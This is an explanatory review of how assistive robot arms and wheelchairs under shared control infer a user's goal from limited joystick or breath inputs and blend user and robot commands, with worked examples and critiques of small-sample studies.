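# Inferring the User's Goal in Shared Control of Assistive Robot Arms and Wheelchairs

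## What is shared autonomy, and why must the robot guess the user's goal?

In shared autonomy, also called shared control, the user's commands and the robot's own decisions together determine how the robot moves. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues treat the two terms as one in *Shared Control/Autonomy* because their usage overlaps so much, though some have proposed separating them. Assistive robotics was the most common application in the 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 that they reviewed. Someone with a spinal cord injury, for example, may steer a robot arm or a powered wheelchair with a small joystick, a breath-operated switch, or a brain interface. These devices can send only a few coarse commands, so the software in many of these systems estimates what the person is trying to do and adds its own movements.

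An eating experiment in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) shows the difficulty. A person wanted one of three bites of food on a plate and used a joystick with two axes and one button to control the Mico, an assistive arm sold by Kinova, which held a fork. The hard part was bringing the fork directly above the chosen bite with its tip pointing down. Once the fork was in place, the person held the button down, and the arm lowered the fork, speared the bite and served it without further help.

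### Six movements and a two-axis joystick

A degree of freedom is one independent way an object can move. A fork in the air has six: it can shift sideways, forwards and up or down, and it can turn about three axes. The joystick controls two at a time. The usual solution is mode switching, in which the user presses a button to change which movements the joystick controls. The fork task needs three modes of two movements each. An arm that must also open and close its gripper has a seventh movement to control, and Herlant, Weinstein-Raun and Srinivasa point out in *Shared Control in Modal Teleoperation* that a two-axis joystick then needs at least four modes.

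In direct teleoperation, the robot carries out these commands and adds nothing. People normally operate such arms this way, and *Point and Go* (2025) describes mode switching as the current control standard.

For *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa interviewed three people who used Kinova's JACO arm at home every day, and all three had trouble changing modes. Simple tasks such as eating took so many movements that the users often gave up and relied on their caregivers. They also found it hard to remember which mode the arm was in, which Kinova's own employees said could be "a real nightmare". For some JACO users, even pressing the button is difficult or impossible, according to interviews by Herlant, Weinstein-Raun and Srinivasa.

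The same team, which had interviewed only three people, also measured the problem. Six able-bodied people used a Mico arm and a three-axis joystick to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew the lid of a coffee jar. On average, they spent 17.4% of their time changing modes, including the time the joystick stood still before and after each switch. Each change took about one to three seconds, depending on the modes involved. The method probably wastes more time than this, because the figure leaves out the time people lose by making movements one after another that a free hand would make together. The switches did not get significantly faster over half an hour, in which each person made more than a hundred. Half an hour is a short time to practice, but one interviewee who had used the JACO for more than three years still found it "really hard".

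### Between teleoperation and full autonomy

*Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) describes a range of levels from teleoperation to full autonomy, where the robot does everything. Shared autonomy lies in the middle of this range. Hagenow and colleagues trace "shared control" to space robotics work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, when reliable autonomy was not yet possible and signal delays made direct control impractical. The term "shared autonomy" appeared about twenty years later.

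*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes a recent assistive system that can run at different levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the user steers the robot around a kitchen with eye movements, picks each object by looking at it and triggers each action through a brain interface. At the middle level, the user selects a landmark and the robot drives there alone. At the top level, called "full automation", the user picks only a food or drink item and the robot does the rest. In the fully autonomous condition of the fork experiment, by contrast, the algorithm chose the bite, so a user might reasonably accept one system and object to the other despite the similar labels.

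Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that human and robot involvement are separate quantities, so more of one need not mean less of the other. If so, a single line from "human" to "robot" can't represent both. In their account, shared autonomy requires some goal-directed involvement from both while the robot is running. The fork task fits this description because the person can push the joystick while the robot turns the fork, with both active throughout.

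*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to divide the work between person and robot. They can pass control back and forth at set points, the person can position the robot's hand while the robot orients it, or the system can continuously combine both sets of commands. Continuous combination requires the most accurate estimate of the user's goal, because the robot's commands can oppose the user's at any moment.

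### Why not ask?

A robot arm that lines the fork up perfectly over the wrong piece of food has failed, because it must target the piece the user wants. With three bites on a plate, the user could simply be asked. Participants in the fork experiment did say aloud which bite they wanted, but only so that the experimenters could check whether they got it. The robot had to infer the choice from their joystick input.

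Javdani and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that many goals lie on a continuum. A person has a particular spot on the table in mind when putting down a cup, or a particular bite size when cutting food, but cannot state it exactly. They also cite earlier work in which requiring explicit communication made collaboration less effective. Every question takes time to answer, and with a slow input device, answering may take as much effort as the movement it was supposed to save.

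The case for guessing the user's goal is strong when goals are continuous and weaker when they are distinct objects, especially now that a robot can accept spoken descriptions. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), a user at home specified household objects by name. Over successive sessions, the user learned that "cup with lid" worked better than "cup", and that objects had to be in the camera's view. Such interfaces are still rare in the research. The review by Hagenow and colleagues includes four papers that used them and 54 that used joysticks, keyboards and similar devices.

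Stated goals can also become outdated. Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa noticed from participants' remarks that some changed their minds mid-movement about where to grasp an object. A system that relies on explicit instructions needs a new one each time this happens. If the robot instead infers the goal from the joystick commands the user is already giving, the user doesn't have to do anything extra. However, these commands are only indirect evidence of the goal, and the robot may misread them.

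### The parts of a guess

The software starts with a goal set, the list of outcomes it treats as possible, such as objects to grasp. For the plate, the goal set is the three bites. The software then maintains a belief, which is a probability for each goal in the set. Before the person moves, and with no reason to favour any bite, each gets a probability of one third. A push to the left raises the probability of the left-hand bite and lowers the others. If the person wants the napkin, the software cannot infer that from any push, because the napkin is not in the goal set.

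The software needs a measure of progress to judge what a push means. One such measure is cost-to-go, the total cost remaining between the present position and a goal. Javdani and colleagues assign a constant cost to every moment the fork is far from its target and a smaller one as it gets close, so at a distance the cost-to-go behaves much like the remaining travel time. A push that shortens the trip to the left-hand bite and lengthens the trip to the right-hand one is evidence that the user wants the left-hand bite.

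How strongly an action counts as evidence for a goal depends on the model of the user. Many systems use a noisy-rational model, which assumes that an action becomes exponentially less likely as its cost for the person's goal rises, so each additional unit of cost divides the probability by the same factor. Small detours therefore remain plausible, while large ones count heavily against a goal. The rationality coefficient sets how steeply the probability falls, and at a high value even small errors are treated as unlikely.

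The designer has to decide what to assume the user is minimizing, such as distance or time, and mode switching shows why this matters. Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa had 15 people steer a simulated dot around obstacles, using one mode for vertical movement and another for horizontal. On one map, the shortest route ran through a tunnel that required frequent switching. Nearly everyone took the tunnel when switching was instant, but some people went the long way round when each switch brought a delay of a second or more. Under a model that counts only distance, the detour would look like clumsiness or, worse, a sign that the person was heading somewhere else. It makes sense once switching time is included. People were in the mode that was optimal under this time-based model 73% of the time on the tunnel map and more than 90% of the time on the other two. This is decent support for treating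 users as roughly efficient, at least when the task is this simple.

Once the software has a belief about the user's goal, it must determine how strongly to act on it. Arbitration is the rule that sets how much the user's command and the robot's command each count. One common rule takes a weighted average of the two, giving the robot's command more weight as confidence in the guess rises. Mode switching also complicates arbitration, because the joystick controls only two movements at a time while the robot can act on all six. Herlant, Weinstein-Raun and Srinivasa warn that if the software is confident and wrong, the user will be unable to overpower it, and that the risk is greater when the robot also moves in directions outside the user's current mode.

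### What studies measure

Assistance can be judged in several separate ways. In the fork experiment, success meant getting the bite the person had named. Completion time covered only the alignment step. The experimenters measured input effort by how much the joystick moved and how often people switched modes.

Workload is broader than input effort because it includes mental demand and frustration, and people usually rate it themselves. The NASA task load index, a questionnaire, was the most common way to measure it in the papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed. Preference is which system a person would choose. To measure it, Javdani and colleagues asked people to rate each method after using it and to rank all the methods at the end. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the robot. Sense of agency is a person's experience of causing and controlling what happens. The closest measure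 of it in the fork experiment is a seven-point rating of the statement "I felt in control".

One of these outcomes can improve while another gets worse. In the fork experiment, methods with more assistance were generally faster but left people feeling less in control. Perceived speed can also differ from measured speed. In a further experiment by Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa, 13 able-bodied people steered the simulated dot while the computer sometimes switched modes for them. They preferred the help, and their preference closely followed which version seemed faster to them (a correlation of 0.89), although measured completion times did not differ significantly.

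### How much can ten people show?

Many of these experiments are small. Of the 195 papers in the review by Hagenow and colleagues, 41 had fewer than two participants. The median was 10 among studies with more than two.

Researchers can learn more from such numbers with a within-subjects design, in which every participant uses every control method. Each person is compared with themselves, so differences in joystick skill matter less. The drawback is that participants improve with practice, which favours whichever method comes last. Javdani and colleagues dealt with this by varying the order of the methods across participants. In the *CoNav Chair* (2025) wheelchair study, however, all 21 participants drove manually first and with shared control last, so any advantage of shared control over manual driving may partly reflect familiarity with the course.

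By a standard power calculation, a paired comparison of two methods with ten participants has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the standard deviation of the individual differences. For a difference half that size, the chance drops to about 30%. Such a study may well detect a big saving in time but will usually miss a moderate difference in preference or trust, so a finding of "no significant difference" is very weak evidence that people are indifferent. A somewhat larger sample may still be too small. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024), which concerns how people and artificial agents communicate, reports that its experiment, with 25 participants, had a 41% chance of clearly supporting one of its hypotheses.

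Positive findings from small samples can be unreliable too. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes three studies on whether involvement in a robot's actions increases trust. The initial effect was statistically significant but failed to replicate with a larger sample. Treating repeated ratings from one person as independent can also make a sample look bigger than it is. The preference test in the mode-switching experiment has 154 degrees of freedom with 13 people, which suggests that it did this. Javdani and colleagues avoided the problem in the fork experiment by averaging each person's trials, so that each participant counted once.

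The remaining problem is who the participants are, and recruiting more people like them would not solve it. The fork experiment recruited 23 able-bodied people and gave them five minutes of practice. An earlier grasping experiment in the same paper had ten participants, nine of them men and all with experience in robotics. *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), a study of a wearable robotic hand, calls its able-bodied sample a critical limitation and adds that short laboratory sessions reveal little about fatigue or trust in daily use. The intended users may differ in what they expect as well as in how they move. Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, found signs that people with milder mobility limitations expected more of a feeding robot. If that pattern extends to people with no limitation, able-bodied volunteers may judge a robot's mistakes more harshly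 than the people who would depend on it.

Recruiting the intended users changes the experiment. For three wheelchair users, *Giving Sense to Inputs* (2025) removed the time limit and replaced the full questionnaires, which can be tiring, with an interview. These sessions tested only the paper's own method, so they don't compare it with any other form of control.

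## How does a robot infer a goal from imprecise commands?

The noisy-rational model gives the probability of a command for a known goal, but the robot receives the command and must infer the probability of each goal. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a paper on robot arms, still lists this inference among the main challenges of shared autonomy. Many systems approach it with maximum-entropy inverse optimal control, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008.

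### From costs to probabilities

Optimal control starts with a cost and finds the cheapest movement. Inverse optimal control starts with a movement and looks for a cost that the movement keeps low. For goal inference, the designer usually fixes most of the cost in advance, for example as distance travelled, and leaves only the goal unknown. Each goal $g$ then has a cost $C_g(\xi)$ for any path $\xi$, and the noisy-rational model gives the path this probability:

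$$P(\xi \mid g) \propto e^{-\beta\, C_g(\xi)}$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the software divides by the total over all possible paths to get a probability. β is the rationality coefficient. A path whose cost is one unit higher is about 2.7 times less likely when β is 1, 20 times less likely when it is 3, and 22,000 times less likely when it is 10. When β is 0, all paths are equally likely, so the user's movements carry no information about the goal.

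Javdani and colleagues cite a proof by Ziebart that the exponential form minimizes the worst-case prediction error. That is a good reason to choose it when little is known about the users, but it isn't evidence that it describes how people behave.

Bayes' rule then turns the probability of a path given a goal into the probability of a goal given the path:

$$P(g \mid \xi) = \frac{P(\xi \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(\xi \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

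Here $P(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$ before the user moves. A goal becomes more probable when the user's path is more likely for that goal than for the others. The software can update these probabilities after every command.

The coefficient's value depends on the units of the cost. A value of 3 with distances in metres is the same as 0.03 with distances in centimetres, so coefficients from different papers are comparable only if the papers measure cost in the same way.

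### Judging an unfinished path

The robot has to guess the goal when the user has completed only part of the path. For each possible goal, the software would have to add up all the ways the user might get there from the current position and compare the total with the same sum from the starting position. A computer can do this exactly on a small grid, but a robot arm with six or seven joints has far too many possible paths.

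Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, replaced each of these huge sums with its cheapest path and a correction for how steeply the cost rises around that path. If the cost is quadratic, the correction is constant and they drop it. With the rationality coefficient written out, their simplified rule is:

$$P(g \mid \text{path so far}) \propto P(g)\, e^{-\beta\,[\,C_g(\text{path so far})\; +\; C_g^*(\text{here to } g)\; -\; C_g^*(\text{start to } g)\,]}$$

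The star marks the optimal path between two points. The bracket is the size of the detour, meaning how much worse the whole trip is than a direct trip, assuming the user moves perfectly from now on. If the rule didn't subtract the direct trip, it would count distant goals as unlikely just for being distant.

If the robot uses the same cost function for every goal, the path so far has the same cost whichever goal the user has in mind, so it cancels out. The robot's belief about the goal then depends only on the starting point and the present position. The robot makes the same prediction for a user who wandered to a point as for one who went straight there from the same start.

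### Two goals and a cup

Suppose the robot's hand starts at (0, 0), with goal A at (−3, 4) and goal B at (3, 4). Both goals are 5 units away and equally likely at first, and the cost of a path is its length.

The user moves one unit straight towards B. B is now 4 units away, so the total path to it is 5 units, with no detour. A is about 4.82 units away, so the total path to it is 5.82 units, a detour of 0.82. B's probability is therefore $1/(1+e^{-0.82\beta})$, or about 0.69 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.92 when $\beta = 3$.

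Suppose a user who wants B first moves half a unit left, to (−0.5, 0), to get around a cup. Including that move, the trip would be 5.22 units to A and 5.82 to B. The detour to A is smaller, so the software wrongly favours A.

| Movement so far | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 3 | Coefficient 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit straight towards B | B: 0.69 | B: 0.92 | B: above 0.99 |
| Half a unit left, around the cup | A: 0.65 | A: 0.86 | A: above 0.99 |

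The coefficient changes how far one goal leads the other, but not which goal leads. At any coefficient, the belief returns to even about 0.76 units after the user turns and heads straight for B. At a coefficient of 10, it goes from above 0.99 for A to about 0.90 for B within one unit of movement. Before the belief shifts, a robot that assists in proportion to its confidence would pull the hand towards A at almost full strength, and the user would also have to undo that movement.

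The calculation is correct, but the cost function has no term for the cup. A designer who cannot include everything the user cares about in the cost function needs a lower coefficient to allow for the omissions. A lower coefficient makes the robot slower to help when the user does move efficiently. With no cup in the way, the probability of B reaches 0.9 after about 0.9 units at a coefficient of 3, but only after 2.3 units, nearly half the trip, at a coefficient of 1.

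### The nearest object or the whole path?

A much simpler method assumes that the user wants whichever object is nearest. Dragan and Srinivasa compared it with their own whole-path method, using the sum of squared speeds as the cost function. They tested both on recordings of eight students who steered a robot arm to one of two objects by moving their own bodies in front of a tracking system. The recordings came from a study of timid assistance, which never took over completely, and aggressive assistance, which did. Afterwards, they applied both methods to every point of each recording and measured how much of the time each picked the right object.

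The whole-path method inferred the right goal for much more of the time (F(1,112) = 1020.95, p < 0.001). An F value compares the difference between the methods with the unexplained variation, and a value of about 4 would have been significant here.

That very large number owes much to where the objects stood. The target was always the farther of the two, because the researchers wanted the robot to start out wrong. The nearest-object method therefore had to fail until the user's input came closer to the target than to the other object. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that if the target had been the nearer object, the method would usually have been right all the time. They estimate that its average success rate should be almost 50 percentage points higher, and that the whole-path method would still do better. The 112 degrees of freedom are also consistent with an analysis that treats 128 results,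 two for each of 64 movements, as independent, although they came from eight people.

*Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2018) tested the nearest-object method more fairly. Twelve able-bodied novices used a three-axis joystick to reach every goal in each of four tasks, so the target was not always the farther object. The nearest-object method still confidently predicted the correct goal for significantly less of the time than the three other methods, including Dragan and Srinivasa's. In most movements, it was uncertain until close to the end. This uncertainty also meant that, on a separate set of recordings by an expert, it spent the least time confidently predicting the wrong goal.

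In the 2012 recordings, the user's goal was also easier to predict under timid assistance (F(1,112) = 7.62, p < 0.01). Dragan and Srinivasa attribute this to people moving less precisely when the robot did more of the work. If they are right, the robot learns less about the goal from the user's commands when its assistance is strong.

### Where the simplified rule goes wrong

Dragan and Srinivasa looked for weaknesses by changing the position of the unwanted object in their recordings. One problem appeared when both goals lay on a line from the starting point. For example, a glass might be 2 units ahead and a jug 5 units ahead, directly behind the glass. While the hand moves straight forwards, neither goal requires a detour, and the probabilities stay equal. If the hand has drifted 0.2 units sideways after moving one unit forwards, the whole trip to the glass is 0.040 units longer than the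 direct route, and the trip to the jug is only 0.025 units longer. The rule then favours the jug, although a slight wobble is no reason to think the user wants it.

At a coefficient of 1, the jug leads by only 0.504 to 0.496. So small a lead would hardly matter to a system that acts on the whole belief, but Dragan and Srinivasa's method picks the most probable goal and then predicts a movement towards it. They suggest starting with a belief that favours the nearer of two aligned goals. They add that people in a crowded room make the same kind of mistake when they think someone walking towards a friend at the back is coming to talk to them, and stop him.

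The other problem was how people moved. Some moved one joint of the arm at a time to break the task into parts, and users differed in how they avoided obstacles. In some of the altered scenes, the rule wrongly favoured the object on the right. The researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because a real user would have taken a different path with the object in its new place. But they conclude that a cost function based on path length and distance from obstacles doesn't adequately describe these users' movements.

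People with a simple input device may have to move in one direction at a time. In the two-goal example, suppose a switch moves the hand either forwards or sideways. If a user who wants B goes forwards first, the probabilities of A and B both stay at exactly 0.5 for the first four of the trip's seven units, whatever the coefficient. If the user goes right first, the probability of B is 0.77 after one unit at a coefficient of 1, compared with 0.69 after moving one unit straight towards B.

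Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, built a system that chooses the control mode expected to best reveal the user's goal. When the user presses a button to request help, the software simulates a movement along each of the robot's dimensions, predicts how far apart the goal probabilities would spread, and switches to the mode that would separate them most. Eight people tried it on a Mico arm, using a two-axis joystick and a head array, which is a set of switches in a headrest. With the head array, they pressed significantly fewer buttons than when they made all the mode switches themselves. With the joystick, they made fewer switches by hand, but the button presses to request help offset that reduction.

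Completion times did not differ significantly. Users finished 148 of 160 trials with the system and 94 of 96 without it, so there is no sign that it made them more successful. The robot's average share of control was 0.27 with the system and 0.25 without it, which was also not a significant difference. It is therefore hard to say whether better inference led to the fewer button presses. Some users switched straight back to another mode without moving, so the robot learned nothing from the change.

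### When the robot confirms its own guess

Once the robot assists, the hand's position no longer depends on the user alone, so the software can treat the robot's movement towards its own guess as evidence for that guess. For example, the user who nudges the hand half a unit left to avoid the cup might then let go of the joystick while the robot carries the hand one unit towards A. If the software applies the simplified rule to the hand's starting and present positions, A's probability rises from 0.65 to 0.80 at a coefficient of 1, and from 0.86 to above 0.98 at 3, even though the user has given no further input.

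A joystick gives only brief velocity commands, so the most obvious path to examine is the one the robot's hand took. Javdani and colleagues point out that the simplified rule assumes the user's inputs alone produced this path. With assistance, they write, the rule would create positive feedback, and the robot would grow more confident in goals it already considered likely. This was less of a danger in the 2012 experiment, because the tracking system recorded the user's body separately from the robot's arm.

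Their solution is to judge each user command separately, from the position where the user gave it:

$$P(\text{command} \mid \text{position}, g) = e^{\,V_g(\text{position})\; -\; Q_g(\text{position},\, \text{command})}$$

$V_g$ is the lowest cost-to-go from the present position. $Q_g$ is the cost of the user's command plus the lowest cost-to-go from where that command alone would lead. The exponent is therefore zero for the best command and falls below zero as the command gets worse. The software multiplies the resulting likelihoods over all the commands so far and applies Bayes' rule. The robot's movements change the position from which the software evaluates the next command, but they don't count as commands. In the example above, the probabilities would not change after the user let go.

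This protection is weaker close to an object. Javdani and colleagues use a cost function that decreases near a target, and they note that a goal's probability rises automatically when the user stays close to it. If the robot has carried the hand there and the user pauses to see what it is doing, the pause will make that goal seem more likely.

### Allowing for changes of mind

In the simplified rule, the user has one goal from start to finish. Jain and Argall allow the goal to change. Before each new observation, their method moves some probability from every goal to the others:

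$$b_t(g) \propto P(\text{observations}_t \mid g) \sum_{g'} P(g \mid g')\, b_{t-1}(g')$$

Here $b_t(g)$ is the belief in goal $g$ at time $t$, and $P(g \mid g')$ is the probability that a user who wanted $g'$ a moment ago now wants $g$. Jain and Argall assume a 0.9 probability that the goal stays the same at each step and divide the other 0.1 among the remaining goals. This makes old evidence count for less over time, so a confident mistake doesn't last long. With two goals and a belief of 0.997 in A, for example, the belief drops to about 0.90 at the next step before the software uses any new evidence, and after ten steps with no evidence it would be 0.55.

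One version of Jain and Argall's method uses only the distance between the hand and each goal. The other also compares the direction of the user's command with the direction the robot would take to each goal, and applies the noisy-rational model to the angle between them. The software averages this over two seconds, so a brief correction such as the step around the cup would count for less. They fitted the rationality coefficient to pilot data and got 0.045, but they don't give the unit of the angle. If the angle is in degrees, a push at right angles to the best direction would be about 57 times less likely than a push in the best direction, but if it is in radians, it would be only 7% less likely.

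Participants also watched an arm replay 30 recorded movements and tried to name the object it was heading for. They found this difficult and often said they were unsure. The version that used both distance and commands was right more often than they were, although participants may have chosen "not sure" rather than risk a wrong answer. Much of the difficulty seems to come from the movements themselves, since even people could not read them reliably.

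On the novices' unassisted movements, Dragan and Srinivasa's rule predicted the goal correctly slightly more often when the user kept to one goal, and Jain and Argall's version with both kinds of evidence did so slightly more often when the user switched. Neither difference was significant. After a switch, however, Dragan and Srinivasa's rule often gave a high probability to the wrong goal, and it scored significantly worse on log loss, which penalizes confident errors heavily (p < 0.01).

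Gopinath and Argall found a much bigger gap in 500 simulated trials. The older rule identified the right goal 59.15% of the time, and the updating method did so 87.43% of the time. But the goal changed repeatedly in these trials, and the simulated user headed straight for it, apart from noise and some missing commands. A method that forgets earlier commands should do well under these conditions.

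Jain and Argall then used both versions to assist the same 12 people. With either version, participants finished faster and switched modes less often than with direct teleoperation, and they finished faster with the version that included their commands than with the distance-only version (p < 0.05). Practice may account for some of this, because participants did all the unassisted trials first and, as the paper describes it, the distance-only version came before the other. Both versions also use the hand's distance from each goal as evidence, and the robot changes that distance whenever it helps, so both are open to the feedback that Javdani and colleagues tried to avoid. Prediction accuracy was measured on unassisted movements, so those measurements cannot show how serious the feedback is.

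The novices were all able-bodied and used a three-axis joystick. Jain and Argall wanted to fit the coefficient to each user and to test more limited devices with people who have motor impairments. They continued this work in a 2019 journal article, *Probabilistic Human Intent Recognition for Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*.

### When the command is not the one the user meant

All these methods take the command that arrives as the command the user intended. With a sip-and-puff device, which reads the user's breath through a tube, this is often a poor assumption. A person may mean to puff softly and puff hard instead, or may forget which kind of puff does what. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2021), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, model these two errors separately:

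$$P(a \mid m) \propto P(a) \sum_i P(m \mid i)\, P(i \mid a)$$

In this formula, $a$ is what the user wants the robot to do, $i$ is the breath action the user means to make, and $m$ is the breath action the device measures. $P(i \mid a)$ covers errors of memory and $P(m \mid i)$ covers errors of execution. $P(a)$ is the probability that the user wants action $a$ in the current situation, so the method needs a good estimate of what a sensible user would do next.

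Suppose a soft puff moves the robot and a hard puff switches modes. Given the situation, there is a 90% chance that the user wants to move and a 10% chance that they want to switch. The user remembers the controls perfectly, but 20% of intended soft puffs come out hard, while 90% of intended hard puffs come out hard. The device then measures a hard puff. The probability that the user wanted to move and produced a hard puff is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probability that they wanted to switch and produced one is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The user probably wanted to move, since that is twice as likely, even though the device registered a command to switch.

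Gopinath and colleagues measured both kinds of error for each person. In one test, participants saw a robot action and had to choose the matching breath action. In another, they saw an instruction such as "soft puff" and had to carry it out. When the software inferred with enough certainty that a command was unintended, it blocked the command or replaced it with the one the user had probably meant. Otherwise it passed the command on unchanged, so the user stayed in control most of the time.

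Ten people used the system to steer a simulated point through a course. The two kinds of assistance significantly reduced completion time, mode switches, mental workload and frustration, and satisfaction rose. This is good evidence that modelling the device can help, but steering a point on a screen is very different from controlling a robot arm that holds a fork. In the researchers' computer simulations, the benefit also shrank when the simulated user often misremembered the controls.

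The errors may come more from how a device's input is mapped to the robot's motion than from how well people control their breath or hands. In a pilot study, the same team restricted a joystick and a head array to the few commands that a sip-and-puff device offers. Performance with both got worse, and results across the three devices became much more similar. If that holds generally, an able-bodied person using a restricted joystick can show some of the difficulties of a sip-and-puff user, though not those caused by the impairment itself.

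### Too many similar paths

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, object to how the noisy-rational model counts alternatives. Suppose two equally good paths lead around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The model gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two more paths on the right, almost identical to the existing one, lowers the left path's probability to 0.25. It seems odd that these near-duplicates should make a person half as likely to go left.

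The noisy-rational model inherits this from an older theory of choice among separate options, such as products in a shop. A robot's possible paths form a continuum, with many near-copies in open space and few in a narrow gap. Bobu and colleagues therefore divide a path's weight by a measure of how many similar paths surround it:

$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\text{similarity of } \xi \text{ to all available paths}}$$

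$R$ is the path's reward, which serves as a negative cost. In the example, the three paths on the right now share the weight of one path, and the left path keeps a probability close to 0.5. LESS stands for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections".

An online experiment compared LESS with the noisy-rational model using 80 people, three of whom failed an attention check. One group chose between a left path and a right path, and 47.5% went left. The other group, of 37 people, chose between the left path and three similar paths on the right, and 41% still went left. The noisy-rational model's prediction of 23% for this second group differed significantly from the result, while LESS's prediction of 47.5% did not. With so few people, the true share could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower, so the experiment is stronger evidence against the noisy-rational prediction than for the LESS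 prediction. Neither model predicted the slight preference for one of the three paths on the right.

In a further experiment, 12 people guided a seven-joint JACO arm by hand while it carried a coffee mug, for example keeping it away from a laptop. The robot then inferred what each person cared about. The arm could take too many paths to list, so the software used a random sample of them. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent answers across samples than the noisy-rational model when each sample had 100 paths or fewer, but the difference disappeared with 300 or more. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the noisy-rational model was more consistent. The researchers didn't know the participants' real preferences, so they could not check which model inferred them more accurately.

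Bobu and colleagues did not test LESS in shared control, where the robot must infer a goal from an unfinished movement while helping with it. Its advantage there may depend on how the robot infers the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa's simplified rule considers only the lowest-cost path to each goal, so extra copies of a path do not change its predictions. LESS would matter more for a system that samples many possible paths. LESS alone would not explain the step around the cup, because the cost function would still leave out the cup.

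## How does policy blending combine two commands, and when does it help?

Once the robot has predicted a goal, it can plan its own movement there, but the user is still giving commands. Policy blending takes a weighted average of the two:

$$\text{next position} = (1-\alpha)\,U + \alpha P$$

$U$ is the next position the user commands, and $P$ is the next position on the robot's own path to the predicted goal. The weight α ranges from 0, where the user teleoperates the robot directly, to 1, where the user's command has no effect. Dragan and Srinivasa introduced policy blending in 2012, and *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as one of the most widely used methods.

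Averaging reduces the effect of the user's mistakes. Suppose the user's command would put the hand 4 cm to the left of a bottle, and the robot's command would put it exactly at the bottle. The hand ends up 2 cm off when α is 0.5 and 1 cm off when α is 0.75. Averaging also shrinks deliberate corrections by the same factor. If the robot has picked the wrong bottle and the right one is 4 cm to the left, the user must command a position 8 cm to the left when α is 0.5 and 16 cm when it is 0.75.

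The robot's path can differ from the user's. A person with a limited joystick may move forwards and then sideways only because the device requires it. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that the robot can plan with a different cost function from the one that describes the user's steering, because its job is to do what the person wants, which may differ from what they command.

### From confidence to control

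Dragan and Srinivasa argue that α should depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction. In their experiment they calculated confidence from distance:

$$c = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{D}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the predicted object and $D$ is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If $D$ is 40 cm, confidence is 0.25 at 30 cm and 0.75 at 10 cm. This measure is easy to compute, but it ignores the other objects. With a glass 10 cm away and a jug 11 cm away, confidence in the glass is 0.75, although the user could easily want either. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest using the probability of the predicted goal instead.

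An arbitration curve turns confidence into α. According to Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, three numbers are enough to describe most of these curves:

$$\alpha(c) = \begin{cases} 0 & c \le \theta_1 \\[2pt] \theta_3\,\dfrac{c-\theta_1}{\theta_2-\theta_1} & \theta_1 < c < \theta_2 \\[2pt] \theta_3 & c \ge \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

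The robot starts to assist when its confidence passes θ₁, and its weight rises until confidence reaches θ₂, where it levels off at its maximum, θ₃. A timid curve levels off below 1, while an aggressive curve reaches 1 soon after confidence passes a low threshold. For example, suppose both curves start at a confidence of 0.2. The timid one rises to 0.6 at a confidence of 0.8, and the aggressive one rises to 1 at a confidence of 0.4. When the hand is 20 cm from the object and confidence is 0.5, the timid robot has a weight of 0.3 and the aggressive robot already has full control.

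Used this way, blending is a predict-then-act method. The robot does little until it is confident in one goal, and then it assists towards that goal alone. Javdani and colleagues included blending in the fork experiment partly to see how much this delay hurts performance.

### Older methods as blends

Dragan and Srinivasa show that many earlier forms of assistance fit the same formula. In a takeover, the robot finishes the grasp once the hand is close enough, so α jumps from 0 to 1. In a potential field, an imaginary force pushes the robot away from obstacles. $P$ is the movement this force alone would produce, and α is constant. A virtual fixture is a software guide that keeps a tool near a set path. $P$ is the user's command projected onto the path, and α is the stiffness of the guide. The tool cannot leave the path when α is 1, and half of each deviation remains when α is 0.5.

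The weight can also differ between components of a movement. In a system by Debus and colleagues, the user pushed a cylinder into a socket while the robot kept it at the correct angle, which amounts to an α of 1 for orientation only.

This common description lets researchers compare very different systems by how strongly they assist. It doesn't explain why one system works better than another, and because α and $P$ can depend on almost anything, nearly any form of assistance would fit it.

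### Can the user always break a standstill?

If the user pushes left at 2 cm per second, the robot's command is 2 cm per second to the right, and α is 0.5, the hand stops. In general, with $u$ for the user's velocity and $p$ for the robot's, the hand stops whenever

$$(1-\alpha)\,u + \alpha p = 0$$

Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the user can always get the hand moving again with a different command unless the arbitration is adversarial, meaning that the robot adjusts $p$ and α to cancel every command the user might try. In the example, if the user pushes forwards instead, the hand moves forwards and to the right unless the robot immediately changes its own command to cancel the new one.

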